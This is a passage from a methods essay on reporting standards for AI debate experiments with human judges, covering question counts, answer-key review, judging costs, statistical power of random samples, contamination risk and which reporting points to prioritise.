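Khan and colleagues' paper shows why a full count is useful. It reports 200 usable questions for human judges, but the ten experiments in its appendix used 247 in total, and it describes each experiment's questions as a different set. Either some questions appeared twice or the figure of 200 excludes some batches. The difference is unlikely to change the paper's conclusions, but a table like the one for OpenTWBench would have shown which explanation is right.

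The team's review of wrong verdicts also covered only part of the answer key. When a human judge chose the "wrong" answer, the team read the transcript and the relevant parts of the story, and could have noticed a faulty key. They did not review verdicts that matched the key, so this review could not catch a faulty key that the judge agreed with. The team manually checked every question before the experiment, but they did so to remove pairs of answers that made no sense together.

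They come close to the standard on item-level data. ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, the project's code release, includes the debates from the human trial and the settings that produce each set of questions. Its files store each question with the right and wrong answer, the transcript and the judge's verdict. QuALITY is public, so a reader can also find the discarded questions and recount how many questions most of the filters removed.

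### Costs and objections

Human judges are expensive, and most teams would rather spend their money on hard questions. Khan and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours to get 6,476 judgements, or at least $5.40 per judgement. At that price, testing 100 extra questions once with a debate and once without would cost about $1,100. That is about 3% of what they spent on judging, but it would be a much larger share of a small pilot study's budget. Most of the other points take only the time needed to write them down.

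A stronger objection is that random samples have little statistical power when most questions are easy. Suppose 90% of a pool is easy, judges score 95% on the easy questions with or without debate, and debate raises their accuracy on the rest from 50% to 70%. Accuracy over the whole pool then rises by only 2 percentage points. An experimenter would need about 3,050 judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain in a random sample, at a total cost of about $33,000. With only the hard questions, 90 judgements in each condition would be enough, at a total cost of about $1,000.

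This is a good reason to keep hard questions as the main test, but the extra sample checks for harm on easy questions, which the main test cannot detect. The experimenter can draw it entirely from the discarded questions and combine the two sets of results with weights. With 100 discarded questions, the comparison would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% about two times in three. It would usually miss a fall to 93%, even though that would cancel nearly all of the 2-point gain. So the sample can rule out serious harm but cannot establish a small overall benefit.

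Model judges cost much less than human judges, so a team can use them to run the protocol on thousands of discarded questions. It can then use human judges on a small sample to check whether people react the same way.

Releasing questions and answers risks contamination, since developers may train later models on them. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in an older Taiwanese test, where 136 of 20,160 test questions also appeared word for word in the parts meant for training or examples, so training on those parts would have exposed a model to the answers. But they could find these duplicates only because the questions were public.

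Researchers can get most of the benefit of openness without publishing new questions. They can release an identifier for each question, whether each model or person got it right, and which filter, if any, removed it. Others could then recalculate the counts, difficulty bands and weights. Checking the answer key requires the text of the questions, which the researchers could share privately with auditors. For questions from a public benchmark, identifiers are enough, because anyone can look up the text.

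### If only three points can be met

A team that can meet only three of these points should choose the ones that other people would find hardest to supply later. We would choose the fresh baseline (5), the random sample (8) and the item-level data (11).

Without a fresh baseline, the reported gain may be partly or wholly regression to the mean, and it is hard to find comparable judges a year later to collect one. Readers also can't tell how the protocol affects the discarded questions unless the experiment includes a random sample. Item-level data lets others reconstruct the filter counts, look for overlap, compare difficulty bands and check the answer key.

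If even a small random sample is too expensive, the team should replace it with the target population (1) and limit its conclusion to questions that would pass the same filters. If a filter uses the answer key, an overseer can't tell which questions the conclusion covers, and the team should say so in the paper.
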